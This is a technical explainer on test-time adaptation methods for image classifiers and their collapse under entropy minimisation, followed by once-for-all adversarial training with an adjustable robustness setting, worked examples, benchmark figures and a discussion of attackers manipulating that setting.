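| Updates | Logits of the A photographs | Logits of the B photographs | Correct | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.50 | −1.00, −0.50 | 4 of 4 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.15, 1.65 | −0.85, −0.35 | 4 of 4 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.35, 1.85 | −0.65, −0.15 | 4 of 4 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.63, 2.13 | −0.37, 0.13 | 3 of 4 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.01, 2.51 | 0.01, 0.51 | 2 of 4 | 0.45 |
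| 5 | 3.55, 3.05 | 0.55, 1.05 | 2 of 4 | 0.39 |

The first update moves the offset by only 0.15 because the two classes push it in opposite directions and nearly cancel. But it also lowers the model's confidence on the B photographs, so they push back less and the next steps grow to 0.20, 0.28, 0.39 and 0.54. The third update moves one B photograph above zero, and from then on that photograph also pushes the offset up. After the fourth, the model labels everything A and nothing opposes the drift. The entropy falls throughout, so an operator watching the loss would see steady improvement while half the answers became wrong.

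The damage remains after the fog lifts. A clear photograph of class B that originally had a logit of −1.5 now has one of 0.05, so the model labels it A.

Collapse doesn't require a distribution shift. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) built a toy problem in which the two classes were overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and +1, and the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The model started with the best boundary, at zero, but the boundary with the lowest entropy was far away, where the classifier predicted −1 for every input.

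### Streams that make it worse

Drift starts slowly in the example because each batch contains both classes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* reports that *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identifies three practical conditions that make adaptation harder: a changing mix of classes, very small batches, and batches that mix several kinds of shift.

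Single-class runs are common in video, where one frame resembles the next. If the first batch in the example contained only the two A photographs, the update would move the offset by 1.08 instead of 0.15. Both B photographs would then be misclassified as A, so one unbalanced batch would do as much damage as four balanced ones. In a network with batch normalisation, such a run also distorts the means and variances.

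A batch of one image always contains a single class. Suppose the model receives only the A photograph with logit 1.5. The offset rises by 1.12, so when the B photograph with logit −1 arrives next, its logit becomes 0.12 and it pushes the offset up further. With a smaller step size, the two classes are more likely to cancel out, but real networks can still fail. The outcome depends on the network as well as the stream. Bar and colleagues adapted two networks without batch normalisation to ImageNet-C one image at a time, with a single corruption at the highest severity in each run. Tent lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 31.4% to 25.5% but raised a vision transformer's from 51.7% to 62.2%.

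Mixed conditions create a different problem because they can require opposite corrections. Suppose fog lowers every logit by 1 and noise raises every logit by 1. The right offset is +1 for fog and −1 for noise, so no single value suits a batch that contains both. If the conditions alternate instead, adapting to fog makes the model worse on the noise that follows. Frequent changes also leave too few images of each condition for the updates to settle.

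### Averaging and restoring weights: CoTTA

CoTTA, a 2022 method that started much of the research on continual adaptation, keeps two copies of the network. A student changes by gradient steps, and a teacher follows it slowly as a moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{tea}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{tea}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{stu}}$$

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the original model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image. Otherwise it uses the teacher's prediction for the unaltered image. Averaging is meant to make the labels steadier than the student's own predictions, so that one bad batch has little effect on the labels for the next.

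CoTTA also restores some weights at random after each update. With $m_i$ equal to 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, each weight becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow m_i\,\theta_i^{0} + (1-m_i)\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is its value before deployment. Press and colleagues give the rate as 0.1% of the weights per step, at which a weight has an even chance of returning to its original value within about 690 steps. Restoration limits forgetting but treats useful and harmful changes alike.

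*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* compares methods on one pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, without resetting the model between corruptions. The error is 43.5% without adaptation, 20.4% with new statistics, 20.7% with Tent and 16.2% with CoTTA.

### Selecting images and limiting drift: EATA and SAR

EATA discards uncertain predictions as well as repeated ones. On ImageNet it learns only from predictions with an entropy $H$ below $H_0 = 0.4\ln 1000 \approx 2.76$, and it multiplies the loss of each by $e^{H_0 - H}$. An image with an entropy of 1 therefore counts almost six times as much as one at the threshold. The filter for repeated predictions helps with single-class runs, since a model that has just seen many dogs stops learning from further dog images.

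EATA then adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters:

$$\beta \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter $i$. The penalty is therefore strongest for changes to the parameters that matter most to the original model. EATA estimates $F_i$ before deployment, which requires some data from the source distribution.

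In the four-photograph example, a penalty that pulls the offset back can prevent collapse. If it pulls with a force of $0.2b$, the offset settles at about 0.23 and all four answers stay right. If the force is only $0.1b$, the offset still passes 1 and the model labels everything A. Without labels, an operator can't directly check whether the penalty is strong enough for a real model. In the same CIFAR-10-C comparison, EATA's error is 17.8%.

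SAR tries to avoid harmful gradients. Images with high entropy tend to produce large, noisy gradients, but filtering by gradient size directly is impractical, so SAR discards images by their entropy instead. It then minimises the worst entropy within a small distance $r$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le r}\; H(x;\theta+\Delta)$$

This favours flat regions, where a small change to the parameters barely changes the entropy, so a noisy step does less damage. As a last resort, SAR keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if it falls below a fixed threshold. In the four-photograph example, the average entropy was still 0.39 when every answer was already A, so with a lower threshold SAR would have reset the parameters too late.

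How much SAR helps depends on the stream. On large shuffled batches of CIFAR-10-C, its error is 20.3%, almost the same as with new statistics alone. In Bar and colleagues' test with one image at a time, Tent lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 25.5%, while SAR raised it to 36.0%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties meant to prevent collapse in both the network's internal features and its outputs.

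### Matching the original confidence: POEM

EATA and SAR limit entropy minimisation but still aim to lower entropy. Bar and colleagues' method, POEM, instead aims to match the distribution of entropies on test images to the one the original model produced on source images. It needs a set of unlabelled source images from before deployment. For each test image with entropy $Z_j$, it computes $u_j = F_s(Z_j)$, the share of source images whose entropy is at most $Z_j$. If the distribution of entropies has not changed, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

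A betting game tests whether they do. The method starts with one unit of imaginary money and updates its wealth after each image:

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\,\bigl(1+\epsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\bigr)$$

POEM chooses the bet $\epsilon_j$, between −2 and 2, using only earlier images. The game is fair when there is no shift, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Suppose the bet is always 1 and fog makes the model less confident, so that $u$ is always 0.8. Each image then multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and the wealth passes 20 at the twelfth image.

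The bet also determines how the model adapts. POEM computes

$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)u$$

and takes as its target the entropy at that position in the source distribution. With $u = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the target is the 72nd percentile instead of the 80th, so a gradient step makes the model slightly more confident. If the model becomes overconfident, with $u = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = -1$, the target is the 28th percentile and the step makes it less confident. Entropy minimisation never does this. When there is no shift, the bet stays near zero and the parameters hardly move.

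POEM raised the vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 67.4% when adapting to one image at a time, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 64.0% for SAR. On the ResNet-50, it beat EATA by only 0.3 points. On ordinary ImageNet images, it kept the original accuracy and changed the parameters far less than the other methods.

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies can trigger adaptation when the images themselves haven't changed. They describe POEM's results over long periods as comparable to those of strong existing methods, and suggest combining it with rules such as resets or a penalty on drift.

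### A longer test and a simple reset

Most of the tests above are too short to reveal a slow collapse, so Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with streams of 7.5 million images. Each image carries two corruptions, and over the stream one grows stronger as the other fades. The team measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination beforehand and chose sequences that keep the difficulty constant, so a fall in an adapting model's accuracy can't be due to harder images. Without adaptation, the network gets about 34% right on the easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones.

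Their own method, RDumb, selects and weights images as EATA does, but doesn't penalize drift. It restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. They chose this interval using corruption types excluded from the main test. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50. The second column covers one pass through the 750,000 ImageNet-C images at the highest severity.

| Method | ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
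|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

EATA's penalty seems to lower accuracy by two points on ImageNet-C, but without it EATA collapses to 1.1% accuracy on the medium CCC streams. CoTTA also appears safe on the shorter test but collapses on the longer one. Updating only the statistics cannot accumulate errors, because the network recomputes them for each batch. On CCC, this approach beats every method in the table except EATA and RDumb.

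RDumb leads EATA by 0.9 to 3.5 points on CCC. On the medium streams, it beat EATA on seven of nine network architectures and trailed by 0.4 and 0.1 points on the other two. The gap was largest on a vision transformer, where RDumb reached 50.2% and EATA fell to 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. These results are stronger evidence against the elaborate methods than for fixed resets, which discard good changes along with bad ones. Bar and colleagues suggest using their betting test to decide when a reset is necessary.

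### Do averaged teachers prevent collapse?

The developers of more elaborate methods have not abandoned them. Shuaicheng Niu, who led the work on EATA and SAR, co-wrote the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. It recommends teacher-student methods as the default when memory allows, and reports that CoTTA remains stable over repeated rounds of corruptions, while Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of CIFAR-10-C.

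Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, dispute this and argue that averaging only delays collapse. If the teacher keeps a share $\beta$ of its weights at each step, then after $n$ steps it is

$$\theta_{\text{tea},n} = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{n-i}\,\theta_{\text{stu},i}$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, the original weights $\theta_0$ make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students' weights, including any errors they learned, and it produces the labels used to train the next student.

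Their remedy is to set $\beta = 1$, so the teacher's parameters never change. This fixed teacher still recomputes its normalisation statistics for each batch, which makes it considerably better than the unadapted model. They first compared the fixed and updated teachers using CoTTA's loss alone, without random restoration.

| Accuracy of the student | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
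|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

A different loss, which makes the features of altered copies of the same image more similar, gave 5.8% accuracy on CCC with an averaged teacher and 31.8% with a frozen one. The frozen teacher comes close to RDumb's average of 32.6% across its three CCC scores without using resets, although the two results may not come from identical test streams.

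Complete methods, including CoTTA with its restoration, also lost accuracy over 20 repetitions. When Sójka and colleagues slowed the updates to CoTTA's teacher by setting $\beta = 0.9999$, it did better than a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100. An operator can therefore tune an averaged teacher for a stream of known length, but not for a service that runs indefinitely.

The survey attributes some of the success of teacher-student methods to the large, shuffled batches of 200 images in the standard CIFAR-10-C test. That test also presents the corruptions in a fixed order, and the few methods that researchers have tested under irregular changes generally do worse. Stream length matters even for Tent. The survey lists Tent's error on ImageNet-C as 62.5%, whereas Press and colleagues found 84.4%, with an unadapted error of 82.0% in both cases. The usual protocol uses 5,000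 images per corruption and theirs used 50,000, which probably explains most of the difference.

The survey concludes that methods built around batch normalisation fail on transformers regardless of the benchmark. It cites driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, where Tent lowered a transformer's score for labelling every pixel from 56.7 to 54.2. That conclusion is too broad, because Tent gained ten points on Bar and colleagues' vision transformer by adjusting the scale and offset of layers that use a different kind of normalisation. There is better evidence that methods need some protection against forgetting on long streams, since both the survey and Press and colleagues report that Tent collapses without it.

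### Small gains and overconfidence in vision-language models

A method that resets after every image can't accumulate errors, but it can still make a model overconfident. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models on 15 datasets under identical conditions. Eight methods adapt to each image separately, and seven carry information from one image to the next.

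Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early method that adjusts the words around a class name, raised a CLIP model's average accuracy on ten specialised datasets, such as aircraft and flowers, from 55.8% to 57.8%. None of the newer single-image methods did better, though the best method with a memory reached 59.4%. On ImageNet and four variants, average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 47.2% with TPT and to 48.1% with the best of the newer methods. Gains were even smaller on models that had already had extra training. On an adversarially trained version of CLIP, only one of the single-image methods tested improved average accuracy, by 0.3 points.

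Adaptation also made the models' confidence less reliable. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 80% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of ten points. On the specialised datasets, TPT raised CLIP's calibration error from 5.7 to 11.3 points, and ECALP, the most accurate method, raised it to 32.2. The single-image methods also became slightly worse at giving low confidence to objects outside their list of classes, losing about one to four points on a standard score.

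Sheng and colleagues attribute this to pursuing accuracy through ever more confident predictions. C-TPT, a variant of TPT that is also designed to preserve calibration, kept calibration error to 6.6 points but lost about half a point of TPT's two-point gain in accuracy.

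## Once-for-all adversarial training: one network with an adjustable robustness setting

Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Tent) developed once-for-all adversarial training (OAT). An OAT model does all its learning before deployment, from labelled images, so it cannot accumulate errors in use as an adapting model can. An operator changes its behaviour only through the robustness weight $\lambda$.

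### The training algorithm

OAT draws a new $\lambda$ for every image and uses it both as the weight in the adversarial training loss and as an input to the network. The loss for one image is

$$\ell(x,y,\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,L(f(x,\lambda;\theta),y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta,\lambda;\theta),y)$$

A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
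2. For each image, draw a $\lambda$ independently from the set {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1}, with equal probabilities.
3. Encode each $\lambda$ as a vector of 128 numbers and pass it to the network's conditioning layers.
4. Run PGD on each image, attacking the network as it behaves at that image's $\lambda$.
5. Compute the loss on the original image and on the attacked one, and add them with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.
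6. Average over the batch and take one gradient step on the shared parameters $\theta$, which include those of the conditioning layers.

Two images in the same batch therefore usually train different settings of the network. Wang and colleagues compare this to dropout, which trains a random part of the network at each step. OAT instead trains the whole network and randomises the loss.

Two possible responses to one photograph show why the network would learn to use $\lambda$. The accurate response gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the original photograph but 0.3 after the attack. The cautious response gives it 0.7 on the original and 0.5 after the attack. The loss on each version is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

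| Response | Loss on original | Loss on attacked | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (0.9, 0.3) | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.325 | 1.204 |
| Cautious (0.7, 0.5) | 0.357 | 0.693 | 0.8 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.424 | 0.693 |

The accurate response has the lower loss at $\lambda = 0.2$ and the cautious one at $\lambda = 1$, with the crossover at about 0.33. A network that takes $\lambda$ as an input can switch between them, avoiding the higher loss that a single response would have at some values of $\lambda$.

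With a weight of only 0.2, the attacked photograph supplies 74% of the loss in the accurate response (0.241 out of 0.325), because the network's error on it is much larger than on the clean one. Small values of $\lambda$ can therefore have a large effect, which may be why four of the six values used in training lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues found that training converges faster when it samples small values more densely.

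### How λ changes the network

The conditioning layers use feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, designed it for answering questions about images, where the text of the question has to alter how the network processes the picture. In OAT, $\lambda$ takes the place of the question. For channel $c$ with values $h_c$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h_c) = a_c(\lambda)\,h_c + b_c(\lambda)$$

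Wang and colleagues put one such layer after every batch normalisation layer. Two small two-layer networks take the encoded $\lambda$ as input. One outputs a scale $a_c$ for each channel, and the other outputs an offset $b_c$. All positions in a channel get the same scale and offset, so the arithmetic for computing them does not grow with image size.

Perez and colleagues point out that the scale can amplify a channel, weaken it, reverse its sign or switch it off. Networks often follow this operation with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The offset then determines how strong a feature must be to get through.

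Suppose a channel responds to fine fur texture, which helps identify dogs but is easy for an attacker to fake. An unattacked photograph of a dog produces a value of 1.5, and an attack on a photograph of a car raises its value from 0 to 2. With a scale of 1, the later layers receive 2 as evidence of a dog. If the scale at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.2, they receive only 0.4. But the dog's value also falls, from 1.5 to 0.3, so the network loses some useful evidence on unattacked photographs.

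FiLM is closely related to the adjustments that Tent makes. Batch normalisation ends by applying its own learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to the normalised value $\hat h$, and the two operations combine into one:

$$a\,(\gamma \hat h + \beta) + b = (a\gamma)\,\hat h + (a\beta + b)$$

At any fixed $\lambda$, the conditioned network is equivalent to an ordinary network with different affine parameters. Tent adjusts those parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled data. OAT computes them from $\lambda$ using a mapping learned from labelled data, so returning $\lambda$ to an earlier value restores the earlier behaviour exactly.

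The encoding of $\lambda$ also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues encode each training value as a different column of a random orthogonal matrix. If the small networks received the bare number, changing $\lambda$ could move the input to their first nonlinear step only along a straight line. With orthogonal codes, they can learn a separate response to each value. On CIFAR-10, the highest clean accuracy was 92.53% with the bare number, 93.16% with codes of length 16 and 93.68% with codes of length 128.

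### Why the first version collapsed

The first version of OAT used FiLM layers with ordinary batch normalisation, and it performed much worse than networks trained separately for each $\lambda$. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the network learned to handle attacked images, but its behaviour hardly changed with $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ moved from 1 to 0.1, robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues report that this version could also do the opposite and fit only the clean images.

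To find the cause, they trained separate ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a fixed $\lambda$, and plotted the stored mean and variance of all 512 channels in the last normalisation layer. The statistics for the non-zero values of $\lambda$ largely overlapped, but those for $\lambda = 0$ were very different, even from those for $\lambda = 0.1$.

A single normalisation layer has to use the same mean and variance for both of these groups. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 when $\lambda = 0$ and a mean of 2 otherwise, with a variance of 1 in both cases. One image in six has $\lambda = 0$, so the pooled mean is 1.67 and the pooled variance is 1.56. The layer maps an average image from the larger group to 0.27, close to the intended 0, but it maps an average image with $\lambda = 0$ to −1.34.

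OAT addresses this with dual batch normalisation, which earlier work had used to separate clean and attacked images during training. It replaces each normalisation layer with two that have separate statistics and affine parameters. All inputs processed at $\lambda = 0$ go through $\mathrm{BN}_c$, and those processed at any other value go through $\mathrm{BN}_a$. Both routes share the convolution weights, which make up most of the network.

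The operator's setting of $\lambda$ determines the route, regardless of the image. At $\lambda = 0$, even an attacked image goes through the "clean" layer, and at $\lambda = 0.2$, even an unaltered image goes through the "adversarial" layer.

Another experiment supports the diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues removed 0 from the training values and kept a single normalisation layer, the collapse disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the network came within half a point of the separately trained networks at the remaining values. But leaving out 0 gives up the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The network's best clean accuracy was 91.5%, while OAT with dual normalisation reached 93.1% in the same comparison.

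The mismatch in statistics is probably only part of the explanation. FiLM's scale and offset depend on $\lambda$, so in principle they could correct the −1.34 in the example above. The experiments show that separate statistics make training succeed, but not exactly why FiLM fails to learn the correction by itself. Later work has looked for other explanations.

### What one network achieved

Wang and colleagues tested OAT on three sets of small images. They used a WideResNet-16-8 for SVHN, a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-40-2 for STL-10, which has fewer training images at a higher resolution. They trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training images) on SVHN and 200 on the other two. They used the PGD-7 attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and steps of $2/255$ in both training and testing.

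The baselines for each dataset were six networks, each trained separately with the same weighted loss at a different value of $\lambda$. On all three datasets, the single OAT network, trained only once, came close to the baselines' clean and robust accuracy, and at some settings it beat them.

On SVHN, the two ends of the range were as follows.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-7) |
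|---|---|---|
| Most robust, λ = 1 | 94.43% | 62.16% |
| Most accurate, λ = 0 | 97.07% | 37.32% |

Moving from the robust end to the accurate end means the network correctly classifies about 26 more of every 1,000 unattacked images but about 248 fewer of every 1,000 attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust setting does less harm only when attackers alter more than about 10% of the inputs. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 1%.

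The 37.32% is surprisingly high for a setting whose loss contains no attacked images. In Balaji and colleagues' test, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of zero. The shared convolution weights presumably retain some robustness from training on attacked images at other settings. This robustness isn't reliable, however. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, found that some choices of training values leave OAT with no robustness at $\lambda = 0$. A related ImageNet network lost all its robust accuracy on the clean route when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, used a stronger attack than PGD-7.

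The robust accuracies at other settings also come from a fairly mild test. A conference reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper called using the same attack for training and testing "a bit too weak". The published version adds SVHN results for PGD-20 and two other gradient attacks, under which OAT stayed close to the separately trained networks, but it does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack would be a suitable test because the network is an ordinary static model at a fixed $\lambda$.

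The same reviewer objected that the trade-off was uneven. Over much of the range, clean accuracy rises while robust accuracy hardly moves, and then robust accuracy falls sharply. In the reviewer's view, OAT had packed several subnetworks together without easing the underlying trade-off. The criticism is fair, but OAT aimed to make existing trade-offs available from one network, and comparing it with dedicated networks is the right test of that aim. Because the trade-off is uneven, an operator can't assume that moving $\lambda$ halfway gives a result halfway between the two ends. There may also be a jump near zero, since $\lambda = 0.01$ uses different normalisation layers from $\lambda = 0$. Someone therefore has to measure both accuracies at each setting the system will use.

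### Settings between the training values

A setting that works at any value is more useful than one limited to the six values used in training, so Wang and colleagues tested the SVHN network at six other values of $\lambda$: 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It matched or beat networks trained specifically for those values. A second OAT network, also trained on 0.6 and 0.8, did about equally well, with slightly higher robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. Drawing $\lambda$ from the whole interval between 0 and 1 during training changed both accuracies by at most 0.2 points but required 10% more epochs.

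This result is not obvious, because orthogonal codes contain no information about order. The code for 0.3 is no closer to the code for 0.4 than to the code for 1. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they encode a value such as 0.15, which has no column of its own. An operator who wanted intermediate settings would have to choose a rule, such as blending the codes for 0.1 and 0.2, and test it.

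Indirect evidence suggests that the network changes gradually between settings. Wang and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows which pixels most affect the loss. In robust networks these plots tend to resemble the object in the image, and in OAT the resemblance grew as $\lambda$ increased.

The choice of training values seems to matter more on CIFAR-10, where Kundu and colleagues found that different sets of values changed OAT's clean accuracy by up to 11 points and its robust accuracy by up to 22. The SVHN results therefore don't show that six values are enough in general. One reviewer had asked for the experiment on CIFAR-10 because researchers know much better what adversarial training normally achieves there.

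### Adding a second control for size

A phone or a robot may also need to save computation. Wang and colleagues extended OAT with a second setting, the width factor, and called the result once-for-all adversarial training and slimming (OATS). At a width of 0.5, the network uses the first half of the channels in each layer. Each convolution then has half as many input and output channels, so it needs about a quarter of the multiplications.

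Narrow and wide versions of the network have different feature statistics, so each width gets its own pair of normalisation layers. With widths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each normalisation layer in the original network becomes six. Each training step draws one batch of images and values of $\lambda$ and processes it at every width. For each width, it runs a new PGD attack against that version of the network, because the images that fool the full network are not necessarily the ones that fool the half-width version most. It sums the gradients from all the widths before updating the shared weights.

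On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, OATS had very similar accuracy to networks with adjustable width but a fixed $\lambda$. At a width of 0.75, its most robust setting was better than theirs by 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 1.34 points of robust accuracy. The conditioning layers added about 1.7% to the number of arithmetic operations per prediction. Wang and colleagues left out a width of 0.25 because the network kept reasonable clean accuracy but had too little robust accuracy to be useful. A device that narrows its network to save power may therefore lose robustness before its clean accuracy drops noticeably.

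*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines what limits OATS when a network contains more widths. In OATS, all widths share the final layer, which turns features into a score for each class, even though their features differ. SOLAR gives each width its own final layer and trains that layer only when its width is active. A prediction takes the same amount of computation as before, because the network still uses one final layer at a time, and the added layers need little storage.

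With eight widths, SOLAR improved on OATS by up to 1.26 points of clean accuracy and 9.01 points of robust accuracy on SVHN, and by up to 4.71 and 7.71 points on CIFAR-10. With four widths, the largest gains on STL-10 and CIFAR-100 were between 1.26 and 2.72 points. These are the best cases among many widths and settings. On SVHN, the smallest version (387 KB) gained 0.57 points of clean accuracy and 1.57 points of robust accuracy, reaching 94.01% and 53.08%. Tareen and colleagues report the best of several runs with different random seeds, so gains of a point or less may partly reflect luck. They also kept PGD-7 as the test attack.

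### Who sets λ

OAT does not detect attacks. If an attack begins while $\lambda$ is 0, the network stays at its least robust setting until the operator raises $\lambda$.

Xie and Yuille encountered this difficulty before OAT. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), they used separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, but acknowledged that the type of image is unknown at inference. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes such networks as needing an oracle to pick the right layer. With OAT, a person chooses the setting instead, which makes the method usable but leaves that person to judge the risk.

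A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked what rule of thumb a user should follow, and suggested that the method would be most useful where a human already takes part in the decision, as in medical imaging. The break-even calculation above offers a partial rule, but it requires an estimate of how often attacks occur, and attackers have no reason to keep that rate steady.

The easiest rules for choosing $\lambda$ use information from outside the image. Since OAT assigns a separate $\lambda$ to each image even in training, a service could set $\lambda$ to 0 for pictures from its own cameras and to 1 for pictures uploaded by strangers.

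A detector could also set $\lambda$ automatically. Suppose it catches 80% of attacked images and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and the system uses $\lambda = 1$ after an alarm and $\lambda = 0$ otherwise. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the SVHN figures give a clean accuracy of 96.9% and a robust accuracy of 57.2%, which keeps most of the benefit of both settings. But an attacker who knows about the detector will try to fool it too, and if that always succeeds, robust accuracy falls back to 37.3%. Another option is to combine the outputs of an accurate model and a robust one instead of choosing between settings.

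### If an attacker knows or controls the setting

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who interferes with $\lambda$, so what follows is inference from the design and the SVHN results.

An attacker who knows the robustness setting $\lambda$ should gain little beyond what the published tests already allow. The PGD attack needs gradients from the network at some value of $\lambda$, and robust accuracy at a given $\lambda$ is meaningful only if the attack uses the same value.

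Keeping $\lambda$ secret offers limited protection. An attacker who has the network but not the setting can look for one perturbation that works across several values, by maximising the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x+\delta,\lambda_k;\theta),y)$$

With six values, this takes six times as many gradient computations per step. It will probably work fairly well because the settings share their convolution weights. Choosing $\lambda$ at random for each image would make the attacker's task somewhat harder, since one perturbation has to succeed at whichever setting is chosen. On SVHN, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability would give a clean accuracy of 95.75%. If PGD-7 had found the worst perturbation for every image, expected robust accuracy would be at least 49.74%, the average of the two settings. An attack stronger than PGD-7 would lower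 this bound.

An attacker gains much more from controlling $\lambda$ than from knowing it. Forcing the setting from 1 to 0 on SVHN would reduce robust accuracy from 62.16% to 37.32% with the same perturbation limit. An attacker who can choose a setting for each image could do still more damage, because some images may withstand attack at $\lambda = 0$ but fail at another value. The attacker might not need access to the software. If the system lowers $\lambda$ when its surroundings look safe, the attacker only has to make them look safe, and if it follows a timetable, the attacker can wait until $\lambda$ is low.

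Forcing $\lambda$ upwards does less harm, but moving it from 0 to 1 still raises the error rate on unattacked SVHN images from 2.93% to 5.57%. Someone who triggers constant false alarms could therefore nearly double the number of mistakes on unattacked images.

An operator can limit these risks by treating $\lambda$ as a security setting. The value should not arrive through the same channel as the image, and the software should reject values outside the range the operator has tested. The published experiments do not cover values below 0 or above 1. The operator can also set a minimum, such as 0.2, so that an attacker who takes over the control can't reach the least robust setting, but this also gives up the highest clean accuracy.

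## Cheaper conditioning, and what separates the clean and robust modes

The FiLM layers that make once-for-all adversarial training (OAT) adjustable need little arithmetic but many parameters. Kundu and colleagues estimate that conditioning a layer with $C$ output channels adds about $4C^2$ parameters. For 512 channels that is 1.05 million, compared with 2.36 million in a 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and output channels. OAT increases a ResNet-34 from 21.3 million parameters to 31.4 million. Kundu and colleagues' alternative, FLOAT (fast learnable once-for-all adversarial training), adds no layers and alters the convolution weights directly.

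### Adding noise to the weights

For layer $l$ with weights $\theta^l$, FLOAT uses

$$\hat\theta^{\,l} = \theta^l + \lambda\,\alpha^l\,\eta^l$$

Here $\eta^l$ is a set of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Each layer has a single learned noise strength $\alpha^l$, which starts at 0.25. If a weight is 0.040 and its noise value is −0.060, the layer uses 0.040 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.025 at $\lambda = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.25$.

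Training uses only these two values of $\lambda$. Each step goes as follows:

1. Split a batch of images in half.
2. Pass the first half, unaltered, through the original weights and the "clean" normalisation layers.
3. Attack the second half with PGD-7 and pass it through the noisy weights and the "adversarial" normalisation layers.
4. Average the two losses and take one gradient step on the weights and the noise strengths.

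FLOAT therefore needs no search for a good set of training values, on which OAT's accuracies depend heavily.

The idea for settings between the clean and robust modes came from an experiment on an older kind of network whose weights are always noisy. Such networks resist gradient attacks better but lose clean accuracy. When Kundu and colleagues scaled down the noise in a trained ResNet-20 of this kind, its robustness fell and its clean accuracy rose. FLOAT gives the operator the same control by multiplying every $\alpha^l$ by a number $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1.

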